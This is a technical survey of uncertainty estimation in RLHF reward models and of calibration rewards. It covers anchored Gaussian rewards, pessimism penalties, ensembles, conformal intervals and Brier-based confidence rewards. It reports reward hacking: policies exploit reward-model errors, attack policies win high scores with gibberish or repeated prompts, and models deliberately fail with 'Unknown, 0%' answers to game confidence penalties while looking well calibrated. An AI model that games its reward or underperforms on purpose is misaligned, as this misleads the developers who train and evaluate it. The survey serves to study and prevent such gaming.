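If the thresholds are at −1 and 1, and people place a response above the low one 84% of the time and above the high one 16% of the time, then z₁ is 1, z₂ is −1, and the response has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the figures are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is 2. The known distance between the thresholds sets the scale for the standard deviation. A single threshold isn't enough to find both m and s, because it gives only the ratio of (m − τ) to s.

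The training loss is the sum of the preference loss and the anchor loss, which is an ordinary three-class classification loss. Fang and colleagues also bound the error in the learned means and standard deviations. The bound depends on the size of the smaller dataset, so a large collection of preferences doesn't make up for having few anchor labels.

In a simulation with known answers, the anchored model recovered both the means and the standard deviations, but models trained on preferences alone did not. The anchored model kept a clear advantage even when the researchers corrupted up to 40% of the anchor labels.

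#### Where the anchor labels came from

The simulation drew each anchor label from the same random opinions as the preferences, as the proof requires, but the experiments on real data did not. Existing datasets rarely contain such labels, so Fang and colleagues scored every response with another reward model, Skywork, or with one of two DeepSeek language models acting as a judge. They set the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of the scores.

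A single scorer thus assigned each response to one class. People may disagree strongly about a response that the scorer always calls good. If the network learned to predict the scorer's classes perfectly, the anchor loss would push the standard deviations towards zero, however much people disagreed. In practice, the preference loss works against this. The network also can't predict every class, so some of the learned spread measures how badly it imitates the scorer. The anchors do supply a unit, but finding out whether the variance in that unit describes human disagreement would take repeated human ratings of the same responses.

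#### Measured gains

The main results are for accuracy, which is how often the model ranks a pair correctly. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench for some of the combinations Fang and colleagues tested, with the range over the three sources of anchor labels. The training sets contain several judgments of each pair, and model sizes are in billions of parameters.

| Training set and model size | Bradley-Terry | Gaussian, no anchors | Gaussian, two anchors |
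|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, 1 | 44.7% | 48.1% | 55.6–67.0% |
| MultiPref, 3 | 71.7% | 73.2% | 78.4–82.1% |
| MultiPref, 8 | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.7–83.1% |
| HelpSteer3, 3 | 79.4% | 78.7% | 79.9–83.8% |
| HelpSteer2, 8 | 87.1% | 88.2% | 87.6–88.8% |

The gains are large where the starting point is weak and close to zero for the largest model on HelpSteer2. On a second benchmark, PPE-P, they are smaller and sometimes negative. For example, the 3-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref with Skywork anchors scored 56.3%, compared with 59.3% for Bradley-Terry.

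Much of the improvement may come from the models that supplied the anchor labels. Skywork scores 93.1% on RewardBench, and the two DeepSeek judges score 86.1% and 81.7%. The anchored models were trained on these scorers' labels, while the baselines were trained only on the preferences. One anchored model reached 83.8% with labels from the judge that scores 81.7%, so the anchored models did not merely reproduce the labels. Still, a fair test of the variance would add the same anchor labels to an ordinary Bradley-Terry model's training data.

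Better evidence about the variance comes from best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N responses and the reward model picks one. Fang and colleagues generated up to 64 responses to each of 500 prompts and judged the picks with a larger reward model. Choosing by a low quantile of each response's Gaussian gave better picks than choosing by a higher one, so the standard deviations helped identify which high scores to distrust. But a quantile is the mean plus or minus a multiple of the standard deviation, and this is the only use of the standard deviation that doesn't need anchors.

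### Fixing the scale with what people already provide

Developers can also fix the scale by assumption. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) attaches the noise to the annotator instead of the response. The difference in rewards is multiplied by the annotator's reliability, which may depend on traits such as age or education. Reliability and reward then have the same scale problem, since doubling one and halving the other leaves their product unchanged. The paper sets part of the reliability formula to a known function in advance, which makes the rest identifiable, but the meaning of the resulting rewards depends on that choice.

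Strength ratings are another source, and some preference datasets already have them. An annotator may say that A is slightly better than B, or much better. Khorasani and colleagues convert these ratings into required leads, measured in fixed units, and find that the leads determine a prompt's noise scale only when they can't be explained by one score per response. Suppose the ratings require A to lead B by 1, B to lead C by 1, and A to lead C by 2. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 satisfy all three, so the leads don't determine the scale. If A must instead lead C by 3, no set of scores fits, and the mismatch gives the model a fixed amount to measure the noise against.

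One comparison can always be explained this way, so it can't determine the scale, and most prompts in their training data have only one pair of responses. They therefore fit a single network that predicts the scale from features of the prompt, using leads from models that had not trained on that prompt. They restrict the network's output to between ½ and 2. They caution that the fitted scale may still reflect unclear prompts, disagreement between annotators, or errors by the models that supplied the leads.

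## Using a reward model's uncertainty to restrain the policy

A policy trained on a reward model's scores tends to find the responses that the reward model overrates. Suppose the reward model scores 200 equally good responses with Gaussian errors. Half of the responses resemble its training data, and their errors have a standard deviation of 0.5. The other half are unfamiliar, and their errors have a standard deviation of 2. The best-scoring familiar response is then overrated by about 1.25 and the best-scoring unfamiliar one by about 5, so the top score nearly always belongs to an unfamiliar response.

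The usual defence, called pessimism, is to lower the score where the reward model is unsure. Subtracting one standard deviation from each score in the example isn't enough, since the leading unfamiliar response still scores 3 and the leading familiar one 0.75. The familiar one wins only if the developer subtracts more than 2.5 standard deviations, or about 3.9 if there are 10,000 responses of each kind. A penalty that works for choosing among a few hundred responses can therefore be too weak for a policy that tries out many thousands in training, even if every standard deviation is accurate.

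### One formula for several penalties

Most versions of pessimism use an ensemble of reward models. The developer can average the members' scores, take the lowest score, or take the average minus a multiple of the variance. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all of these rules from one expression:

adjusted reward = −β log E[e^(−r/β)],

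where r is the uncertain reward, E is the average over its distribution, and β is a positive number that the developer sets.

The derivation assumes an adversary who can replace the reward distribution with a worse one, subject to a penalty of β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two. When β is large, the penalty keeps the adversary from changing much, and the result is close to the plain average. As β approaches zero, the adversary can move all the weight to the lowest score. If the distribution is Gaussian with mean m and variance v, the expression is exactly m − v/(2β), which is the variance penalty.

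Hahami and colleagues illustrate this with ten reward models, where eight give a suspect response a high score and two flag it. In the table's example of such a case, the eight models give a score of 4 and the other two give 0, so the mean is 3.2 and the variance is 2.56.

| β | Exact adjusted reward | Mean minus variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 3.20 | 3.20 |
| 10 | 3.06 | 3.07 |
| 1 | 1.54 | 1.92 |
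| 0.25 | 0.40 | −1.92 |
| Approaching 0 | 0 | No lower limit |

If all ten models give a rival response a score of 2, its score stays at 2 for every β. The rival scores lower than the suspect response at β = 10 but higher at β = 1, where the adversary has raised the combined weight on the two sceptical models from 20% to 93%. At β = 0.25, the variance penalty lowers the suspect response's score below the lowest that any model gave it. Hahami and colleagues call this over-pessimistic because no reweighting of the ten scores could produce a score that low.

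Policy training already has a coefficient, β, that sets the penalty for moving away from the original language model. Hahami and colleagues also use β to set the variance penalty, so the developer doesn't have to tune that penalty separately. Sharing β also deals with the arbitrary scale of preference-trained variances. If all the scores double and the developer doubles β as well, the coefficient 1/(2β) halves and the ranking stays the same. They use one value for both penalties "for simplicity" and acknowledge that the two values need not be equal.

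Probability theory alone doesn't require pessimism either. A Bayesian derivation in the same paper gives the formula with its signs reversed, so uncertainty raises the reward, and the suspect response gets 3.78 at β = 1. Lowering scores is justified only if we expect the policy to search for the reward model's errors.

The paper contains no experiments. It warns that ensembles usually have only three to ten members, and that with five members the estimated variance is typically off by about 71%.

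### Reweighting responses within a group

Many developers now train policies with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to a prompt and compares their scores. A response's "advantage" is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

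One bad score can distort the advantages of every response in its group. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes four responses to a request for a brief, practical tip. A concise, useful answer scored 8. A wordy one full of bold type and buzzwords scored 20, which raised the mean to 9, so the useful answer's advantage was −0.15 and the wordy one's was +1.66. Without the wordy answer, the useful one would have been the best of three, with an advantage of about +1.2.

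The method, UARM, attaches an interval to each score. The reward model learns from numerical ratings instead of choices between pairs, so its intervals have a definite scale. It predicts several quantiles of the rating and uses the median as the score. Conformal prediction then sets the interval's width. The developer holds back some rated responses and finds how wide the intervals must be to contain 90% of their ratings. If 999 held-back responses and a new one from the same source are ranked by the interval width they need, from narrowest to widest, the new one is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places. Intervals wide enough for the 900th held-back response will therefore contain the new rating at least 90% of the time.

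UARM converts each interval into a noise variance n. It estimates the real variation in a group's scores, S, by subtracting the group's average noise variance from the variance of the scores. Each response's advantage is then its score minus the group's mean, divided by the square root of S and multiplied by S / (S + n), so a response with a wide interval has little influence.

This reduces the wordy answer's influence, but the useful answer is still penalized. If the wordy answer has a noise variance of 100 and the others have 1, the wordy answer's advantage falls from 1.66 to 0.40, while the useful answer's goes from −0.15 to −0.22. The useful answer is still below the mean because UARM computes the mean without weights. Weighting the mean by reliability as well would lower it to about 6 and make the useful answer's advantage positive. If the wordy answer's noise variance exceeds about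 173, the average noise variance is larger than the variance of the scores, S drops to almost zero, and the policy learns almost nothing from any of the four responses.

To test whether the intervals identify reliable scores, Pan and colleagues kept the half of the test responses with the narrower intervals and measured how well the scores explained the real ratings. On three datasets, UARM explained 54%, 79% and 99% of the variance, compared with 53%, 77% and 96% for the best competing method on each. The abstract also reports less reward hacking, but Pan and colleagues didn't train a policy in their experiments, so their results don't show whether the reweighting helps one.

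### Evidence from selection and training

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, did train agents against an uncertainty discount, though in small simulated worlds without a language model. In the main test, an agent crosses a grid towards a goal worth 10 points. Trap squares pay 4 points in the reward the agent receives but count against it under the true objective. The agent keeps five estimates of each move's value and also gets ratings from three simulated annotators. It chooses moves by

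average value / (1 + spread of the estimates + spread of the annotators' ratings).

On the largest grid, the agent that discounted for uncertainty entered traps 274 times in the last 100 episodes, 93.6% less than the standard agent's total of about 4,290. On the smallest grid, the standard agent made 16.2 trap visits and the discounting agent made almost none. An agent that measured both kinds of uncertainty but didn't discount for them still made 13.5, so the benefit came from acting on the estimates.

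The set-up favoured the method because Singha programmed one annotator to give far noisier ratings at the traps (a standard deviation of 1.0, against 0.2 elsewhere), which effectively marked them. An agent that used only the spread of its own estimates visited the traps 4 times on the smallest grid, so the discount kept much of its effect without those ratings. It is unclear whether the agent also reached the goal. Its observed return of 9.1 fits a direct walk there, but its reported true return of −4.0 is what it would get by wandering for all 40 steps without arriving.

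Dividing by uncertainty would also be risky with a preference-trained reward model, because the zero point of its scores is arbitrary. Suppose an uncertain response scores 4 with a divisor of 2, and a certain response scores 3 with a divisor of 1. After division, the uncertain response has 2 and ranks below the certain one, which still has 3. If the developer first subtracts 5 from every score, the results are −0.5 and −2, and the uncertain response ranks higher. Singha's proof that the discount always penalises uncertainty assumes positive values.

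In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) tested pessimism in best-of-N selection for language models. They trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary responses to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Its prediction error should be small for typical responses and large for strange ones, so they subtracted it from the reward model's score. The table shows how often the selected answer was correct with 512 candidates per question.

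| Selection rule | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Highest score minus prediction error | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Lowest prediction error, ignoring the score | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the unpenalised reward model had reached 79.3% with fewer candidates before it declined, so the penalty prevented nearly all the damage from searching through more of them. The penalty's strength mattered, as the example with 200 responses suggests. The result was 72.5% when the prediction error had a fifth of the total weight and 81.0% when it had four fifths. But on the other two sets, for which the second network had no training data, the best rule did not use the reward model at all. Much of the benefit may therefore come from choosing typical responses, and less from identifying which scores are reliable.

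Pessimism isn't always the best use of an ensemble either. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a small Gemma model on mathematics problems with several noisy judges. Using the lowest score, or the mean minus the standard deviation, as the reward was less robust to noise than spreading the policy over the answers that different plausible reward functions prefer.

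### The choice of starting model

All these rules need good uncertainty estimates. *RewardUQ* compared four ways of getting them: ensembles of small output networks, ensembles of lightweight adapters, randomly switching off units, and a Bayesian treatment of the last layer. It trained them on three preference datasets and scored them on RewardBench. When a method's intervals for the two responses didn't overlap, its score rose if the ranking was right and fell if it was wrong.

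No uncertainty method performed best throughout. The size of the language model and its earlier training mattered most. The Bayesian layer and the small output networks, which leave the underlying language model unchanged, did much better when that model had already been trained as a reward model. Most earlier work had started from general-purpose models. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence. To improve the penalty, it is probably better to change the starting model before changing the uncertainty method. However, *RewardUQ* deliberately left out policy training, so it doesn't establish that a higher score leads to a better policy.

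### Disagreement on ordinary and extreme responses

Penalizing uncertainty helps only if the reward model tends to overrate the responses it is uncertain about. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgment. They trained two smaller reward models on the gold model's preferences, varying only the random seed, and compared the two models' disagreement on each response with its gold score.

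On ordinary responses, the correlation was −0.05, so disagreement carried almost no information about quality. Bukharin and colleagues conclude that penalising it during training may just add noise. They then trained an attacking policy to write responses that the first model scored highly and the second scored low, and the correlation on those responses was −0.70.

The second figure overstates how well a penalty would work in practice. The attacker earned reward for low scores from the second model, and those scores partly predict quality, so the sample favoured responses with both high disagreement and low quality. Ordinary responses also differ less in disagreement, which makes a correlation harder to see. Still, the contrast suggests that a developer could penalise only disagreements well outside the normal range, instead of subtracting a little from every response's score.

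Bukharin and colleagues instead added about 1,000 of the extreme responses to the training data as examples of bad answers, trained a new reward model, and repeated the attack. Policies trained on the repaired reward models improved for two to three times as many steps before getting worse as policies trained on ordinary ones. In the simulated setting, the repaired models did at least as well as an ensemble with a disagreement penalty. The full procedure took three times as much computing as ordinary training. The attack also worked on leading reward models. One gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and a third to text without punctuation.

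### Mistakes that the whole ensemble shares

Disagreement among an ensemble's members can't reveal an error they all make. If each model's error has a variance of 1 and half of that is common to all of them, averaging ten models lowers the variance to 0.55, and averaging a thousand lowers it only to about 0.50. The spread between the models reflects only the half they don't share. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes this point more generally. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that the gap between the reward of a policy trained on an ensemble and the best achievable reward shrinks as one over the square root of the ensemble's size, but only if the members are unbiased.

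The reward models in real ensembles share many of their parameters. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes a 9.34-gigabyte ensemble in which only 20,480 parameters, all in the output layers, differ between members. The members do disagree, but they all compute their scores from the same features, so a response that produces misleading features can distort all of their scores.

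*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds generalised better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. Both kinds beat single models, but neither eliminated reward hacking, because all the members shared some errors. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* reports the same problem with an ensemble of language models as judges. In its 2026 experiments, accuracy on GSM8K rose at first, then fell while the ensemble's reward kept rising.

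### Good responses that look uncertain

A penalty also makes the policy worse when the variance is too high on good responses. Suppose a correct but unusual proof has a mean score of 3 and a variance of 4, and a routine answer has a mean of 2 and a variance of 0.2. If the developer subtracts half the variance, the proof gets 1.0 and the routine answer gets 1.9, so the policy learns to give the routine answer.

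A reward model trained on preferences is prone to this because its loss raises the variance on pairs that it ranks the wrong way. In each such pair, the model overrates one response and underrates the other. The penalty corrects the overrated response's score but also lowers the other score, which was already too low.

The policy then produces fewer penalised responses. If the developer collects new labels on the policy's output, the reward model gets fewer examples that could correct it, and the variance may stay high. The developer can guard against this by having people label some of the most heavily penalised responses before training starts.

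### Coverage after the policy moves

UARM guarantees how often its intervals contain the true rating, but only on average and only for new responses from the same source as the held-back ones. If a tenth of the held-back responses are strange, intervals that contain the true rating for 98% of ordinary responses and 18% of strange ones have 90% coverage overall. If a policy then learns to write only strange responses, coverage falls to 18% without violating the guarantee.

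Pan and colleagues also prove a stronger result, that coverage approaches 90% for nearly every kind of response as the amount of data grows. They assume that the predicted quantiles converge on the true ones and that new responses come from the calibration distribution. In their limitations section, they acknowledge that a severe distribution shift during policy training may make the intervals less reliable, and they leave recalibration during training to future work.

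Selecting among responses can break the coverage guarantee even before the policy changes. A 90% interval misses the true rating for one response in ten. If half of those misses are overestimates, five responses in every hundred have a true rating below their interval. Choosing the response with the highest lower bound favours those five, because their lower bounds are too high. The chosen response's true rating can therefore fall outside its interval far more than 10% of the time.

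Liu and colleagues prove that, under this selection rule, the gap between the chosen response and the best available one shrinks as one over the square root of the number of training examples. But they assume that the reward is a linear function of known features and that the examples are independent draws from one source. A policy that searches for text where the features are misleading violates the first assumption.

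### Responses that are wrong and look certain

When the developer subtracts the uncertainty from the score, a bad response gets the most reward if it has a high score and a small variance. Such a response is probably easier to find when one network produces both numbers, because the variance output usually depends on the same internal features as the score. In training, the loss lowers the variance on pairs that the model ranks correctly, so features typical of obvious winners, such as a clear structure or a confident tone, can come to both raise the score and lower the variance. A policy that imitates those features without the substance then increases its reward in both ways. If two separately trained networks produce the numbers, the same text has to cause errors in both.

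The results of Yu and colleagues complicate this argument. Their second network worked much better when trained to predict the reward model's features than when trained to predict those of a random network (81.0% against 74.9% on GSM8K, at the best setting for each). An uncertainty estimate may need to be related to the reward model to detect where the model's scores fail. But they tested the penalty only by choosing among 512 responses from a fixed language model, so no policy could adapt to it.

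None of these studies provides direct evidence that policies exploit the penalty itself. The attacker in Bukharin and colleagues' work looked for responses with high scores and high disagreement, whereas a policy exploiting the penalty would need high scores and low disagreement. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss responses that fool every model. Singha's agents trained against a discount, but on small tasks, and one of the two uncertainty signals came from annotators whom the agents couldn't influence. Sun and colleagues trained a language model against PURM's overlap penalty and got a better policy, but a win rate doesn't show whether the policy still produced bad responses that escaped the penalty.

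The indirect evidence is stronger. The late collapse under several judges and the errors shared by whole ensembles both show that policies can produce responses that every evaluator overrates, and a disagreement penalty subtracts little from the reward for those responses. A developer could test whether a learned variance fails in the same way by recording it throughout policy training alongside independent judgments of quality. If the variance falls as the responses get worse, the policy has learned to exploit it.

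## Rewarding a language model for the confidence it states

A proper scoring rule alone isn't enough when a language model controls both its answer and its stated confidence, because the model can get a perfect score by giving a wrong answer at 0% confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking. The model doesn't have to intend this, because reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely.

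### A question with a 30% chance of success

Suppose a model that tries its best gets a question right 30% of the time. The table compares an honest attempt with a deliberate failure under four rewards.

| Reward | Real attempt, 30% confidence | Wrong on purpose, 0% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Minus the Brier penalty | −0.21 | 0 |
| One point if correct, minus twice the Brier penalty | −0.12 | 0 |
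| One point if correct, minus the Brier penalty | 0.09 | 0 |
| One point if correct, confidence ignored | 0.30 | 0 |

If a model has a 30% chance of answering correctly and states 30% confidence, its Brier penalty averages 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. If it fails on purpose and states zero confidence, the penalty is zero. The attempt earns an average of 0.30 for correctness, which is more than the 0.21 penalty. If the penalty were doubled to 0.42, the model would score higher by failing on purpose.

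If a model has probability p of answering a question correctly and the penalty has weight k, an honest attempt earns p − kp(1 − p) on average. Deliberate failure earns more whenever p is below 1 − 1/k. That never happens with k = 1, but it happens below 50% with k = 2 and below about 67% with k = 3. Without the point for correctness, deliberate failure earns more on every question the model isn't certain to get right.

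The individual scores show how training leads the model to the loophole. Under the doubled penalty, a correct answer at 30% confidence scores only 0.02 and a wrong one scores −0.18. If one of the model's eight sampled responses to this question is "Unknown, 0%", it scores 0, which is above the likely average for the group. GRPO, the training method from the last section, then makes that response more likely.

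### Conditions for a reward that resists gaming

Tan and colleagues describe a reward by two functions of the stated confidence c. A correct answer earns f(c) and a wrong one earns g(c), so the expected reward is

E(c, p) = p f(c) + (1 − p) g(c).

They call the reward non-hackable if it meets three conditions:

- **Interpretability:** f rises with c, and g falls.
- **Proper scoring:** for every p, the expected reward is highest when c = p.
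- **Best effort:** the expected reward for an honest report, E(p, p), rises with p.

The pure Brier penalty fails the best-effort condition. If a model's chance of success is p, an honest report has an expected score of −p(1 − p). This falls as p rises from 0 to 50%, so a model with a 30% chance of success can raise its expected score by lowering that chance. Tan and colleagues also show that interpretability follows from proper scoring, so a developer has two conditions left to check.

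Their main theorem reduces the best-effort check to one comparison. If honest reporting is optimal, the slope of E in c must be zero at c = p:

p f′(p) + (1 − p) g′(p) = 0.

The slope of the honest reward E(p, p) is

f(p) − g(p) + p f′(p) + (1 − p) g′(p),

and the last two terms cancel, leaving f(p) − g(p). Greater ability therefore raises the reward wherever a correct answer earns more than a wrong one at the same confidence. Because f rises and g falls, the gap between them is smallest at the lowest confidence. A properly scored reward passes if, as the confidence approaches zero, a correct answer still earns at least as much as a wrong one.

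The full statement uses a function h(c) = f′(c) / (c − 1) = g′(c) / c. If h exists and is never positive, and f is at least as large as g near zero confidence, then gaming never earns more than honest effort. If h is also negative everywhere, gaming always earns less. A reward for correctness alone meets only the weaker condition, because failing on purpose never helps but every stated confidence earns the same.

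With the doubled Brier penalty, a correct answer at zero confidence earns 1 − 2 = −1 and a wrong one earns 0, so the reward fails because it favors the wrong answer. With the single penalty, both earn 0, so the reward passes, but only barely. The logarithmic score fails with any finite bonus for correctness, because a correct answer at zero confidence receives an infinite penalty.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had already proved that when the reward is one point for a correct answer minus a Brier penalty, a model does best by giving its most accurate answer and stating its confidence honestly. They noted that the same construction works for any bounded proper score if the bonus for correctness is large enough. Tan and colleagues extend the result to bonuses that vary with the stated confidence. They also show that the logarithmic score can be kept by reducing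 its weight and barring confidences very close to zero. With a weight of about 0.19, gaming raises the reward only at confidences below 1/203, and their models could not state a confidence below 1/202.

### What the models learned

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5, a language model with 3 billion parameters, on two sets of mathematics problems (BigMath and DeepMath-103K) and two versions of HotpotQA, in which the model answers questions from supplied passages. One version removes two passages at random from each question, which makes the question harder if a relevant passage is lost. The table gives the accuracy after training for some of the rewards.

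| Reward | HotpotQA-Modified, easy | HotpotQA-Modified, hard | DeepMath, medium | BigMath, medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 21.0% | 39.4% | 75.5% |
| Brier penalty only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Logarithmic score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness, log score | 20.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 69.8% |
| Correctness, double Brier penalty | 53.0% | 9.6% | 0.0% | 75.2% |
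| Correctness, single Brier penalty | 63.2% | 20.3% | 38.0% | 74.8% |
| Correctness, log score with low weight | 62.7% | 20.9% | 40.6% | 74.3% |
| Brier-log hybrid | 61.1% | 19.2% | 22.6% | 74.6% |

Training on the pure scores destroyed the model's ability to answer, as the arithmetic implies. Compared with training on correctness alone, the doubled penalty cut accuracy on HotpotQA-Modified from 0.63 to 0.53 on easy questions and by about half, from 0.21 to 0.10, on hard ones. The single penalty kept accuracy within one percentage point of correctness-only training on both.

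Tan and colleagues show three questions from the last training step under the doubled penalty, with eight responses to each. For one question, all eight responses named the same company, with confidences of 60 or 70 out of 100. For another, six responses were non-answers at 0 and two were attempts, at 60 and 70. For the third, all eight were non-answers such as "Unknown", at 0. Every attempt had a stated confidence above the 50% break-even point, though Tan and colleagues picked these examples by hand.

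The incentive doesn't always have this effect. The doubled penalty barely changed accuracy on BigMath, even on its hard problems. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 did not game the penalty on DeepMath either, although the smaller Qwen 2.5 had collapsed there. Tan and colleagues leave the reasons to future work. Part of the reason may be that reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that the model already produces sometimes. A model is more likely to answer "not enough information" when a question has missing passages than when it is given a mathematics problem, which it usually answers with a number.

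#### Gamed models can look well calibrated

Measures of confidence alone don't reveal the problem. One common measure, calibration error, is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. When Tan and colleagues trained Gemma 4 (E2B), a small Google model, on the pure logarithmic score, its calibration error was only 0.005, but it answered nothing correctly.

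The doubled penalty made Gemma look better than the single penalty on two other measures. Its average Brier penalty was 0.12 instead of 0.21, and the chance that a correct answer had a higher stated confidence than a wrong one was 90% instead of 73%. Someone who compared the two models only on these measures would choose the gamed one, even though it answered only 30% of the questions correctly, compared with 42% for the other.

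Overall accuracy can hide gaming too, because a model may improve on easy questions while it gives up on hard ones. A developer should therefore plot accuracy separately for each difficulty level and count the non-answers.

### The cost of a sound reward

Even a non-hackable reward can weaken the incentive to learn hard questions. If the reward is one point for a correct answer minus the Brier penalty, a model that has probability p of being correct and states p as its confidence earns p² on average. Raising p from 10% to 20% adds only 0.03 to the average reward, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 0.17. With a reward for correctness alone, both improvements would add 0.10. A large predicted variance in regression has a similar effect, because it reduces the influence of hard examples on the loss.

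The results for Qwen 3 on HotpotQA-Modified fit this explanation. On the hard questions, the model gave non-answers 27% of the time before training, 25% after training with the single Brier penalty, and 6% after training on correctness alone. Its accuracy on those questions was 18.9% with the penalty and 21.3% without it.

The Brier-log hybrid gives a reward of c, the stated confidence, for a correct answer and c + log(1 − c) for a wrong one. It is strictly non-hackable, but when the probability p of being correct is small, an honest attempt receives only about half the reward it would under the single Brier penalty. That may be why the model trained with the hybrid lost so much accuracy on DeepMath.

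In return, the hybrid penalises overconfidence more than underconfidence. If the true chance is 70%, overstating it by 20 points reduces the expected reward by 0.13, and understating it by 20 points reduces it by 0.05. Under the Brier penalty, either error reduces it by 0.04. Tan and colleagues constructed a range of non-hackable rewards that favour one error or the other. The models' average confidence mostly shifted in the expected direction, so a developer can choose which error to discourage.

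A sound reward also doesn't guarantee that a model learns to report its confidence honestly. In several runs that Tan and colleagues discarded, the average stated confidence stayed near 10% for hundreds of steps while accuracy kept rising. In one response, the model named the right company, explained that a passage identified it directly, and gave a confidence of 10 out of 100. It had probably treated the scale as 0 to 10. The problem mostly disappeared when the researchers repeated the runs.

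### Training the confidence without the answer

A developer can also close the loophole by letting the reward change only the stated confidence. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) had the model write its answer first, then treated that answer as fixed and trained only the confidence, using the logarithmic score. The chance of being right is then constant within each training step, as the proof for proper scores assumes.

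They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA. The calibration error fell from 0.35 to 0.02, and accuracy stayed at 63%. When Tan and colleagues used the same score to train answers and confidences together, accuracy fell to almost zero. In the first experiment, which trained only the confidences, the answers could still have changed by accident because the same weights produce both, but the reward gave no advantage to wrong answers.

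The improvement only partly carried over to new subjects. On medical exam questions, the calibration error fell from 0.45 to 0.11. On commonsense questions, it stayed at about 0.29, although the model's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than before.

This method doesn't teach the model to answer better, so a developer who wants better answers has to train for them separately. Damani and colleagues tried this by training one model for correctness and then a second large model to predict when the first was right. On HotpotQA, the calibration error was 0.07, compared with 0.03 for their joint reward. On mathematics, both approaches had an error of 0.10, and the second model was better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But the two-model approach roughly doubles the number of large models to train and run.

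### How rewarding correctness alone breeds overconfidence

Most reinforcement learning for reasoning gives a point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise, so a guess can raise the score but never lower it. Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* compares this to a school exam with no penalty for wrong answers, where a pupil who wrote "John Smith" for every unknown name might gain about one point over their whole time at school.

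Damani and colleagues measured how such a model reports its confidence. They trained Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters) on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. A third of the questions kept both relevant passages, a third kept one, and a third kept neither. They then tested the model on new HotpotQA questions and on six other datasets.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy elsewhere | Calibration error elsewhere |
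|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness, single Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The figures for the model trained on correctness alone are what we would expect if it stated close to 100% confidence every time. It was right 63% of the time on HotpotQA and 53.9% of the time elsewhere, so constant 100% confidence would exceed its accuracy by 0.37 and 0.46. Its stated confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. Its calibration error on HotpotQA was lower than before training, but apparently only because more of its answers were right.

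A reward for correctness encourages guessing but doesn't favour any particular stated confidence. Damani and colleagues asked the model trained with this reward to state its confidence only at test time, so training had never scored its stated confidence. A reward model trained on human preferences can raise stated confidence more directly. Bani-Harouni and colleagues cite Leng and others, who found that these reward models give higher scores to responses that express high confidence.

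Asking the correctness-trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence helped only slightly, lowering the calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34. Most of the improvement came from the confidence reward, but the remaining error of 0.21 on the other datasets is still large. When Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to one question on unfamiliar datasets, the confidences for mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 100%. A developer can check for this inconsistency without knowing the right answers.

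### Rewarding abstention

A developer can instead give the model credit for declining to answer. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) propose a score of 1 for a correct answer, t for abstaining and 0 for an error. If an answer has probability p of being correct, attempting it earns p on average, so the model should answer when p exceeds t. The incentive is the same if a correct answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and an error loses t / (1 − t) points. The penalty is 3 points for a threshold of 75% and 9 points for 90%. They had set out the underlying argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025).

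One proposal, called an open rubric, is to state the scoring in the question itself. No single threshold suits every use, because a wrong guess at what an acronym stands for does less harm than a wrong load limit for an elevator.

Stated confidences and abstention thresholds are closely related. Suppose the model faces the same question under every threshold t from 0 to 100%. It states one confidence c, then answers wherever t is below c and abstains elsewhere. Under the error-penalty version of the score, a correct answer earns c on average over all thresholds and a wrong one earns c + log(1 − c), which is the Brier-log hybrid. Weighting the thresholds in proportion to 1 − t, so that low ones count more, produces a point for correctness minus the single Brier penalty.

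Tan and colleagues, building on work by Wu and others, prove that every reward that meets at least the weak version of their conditions is a weighted average of this kind, apart from constant points for right and wrong answers. This form also explains why a model doesn't gain by giving up. An honest model answers only under thresholds where its expected score is positive and scores zero under the others, so its expected total can't fall below zero.

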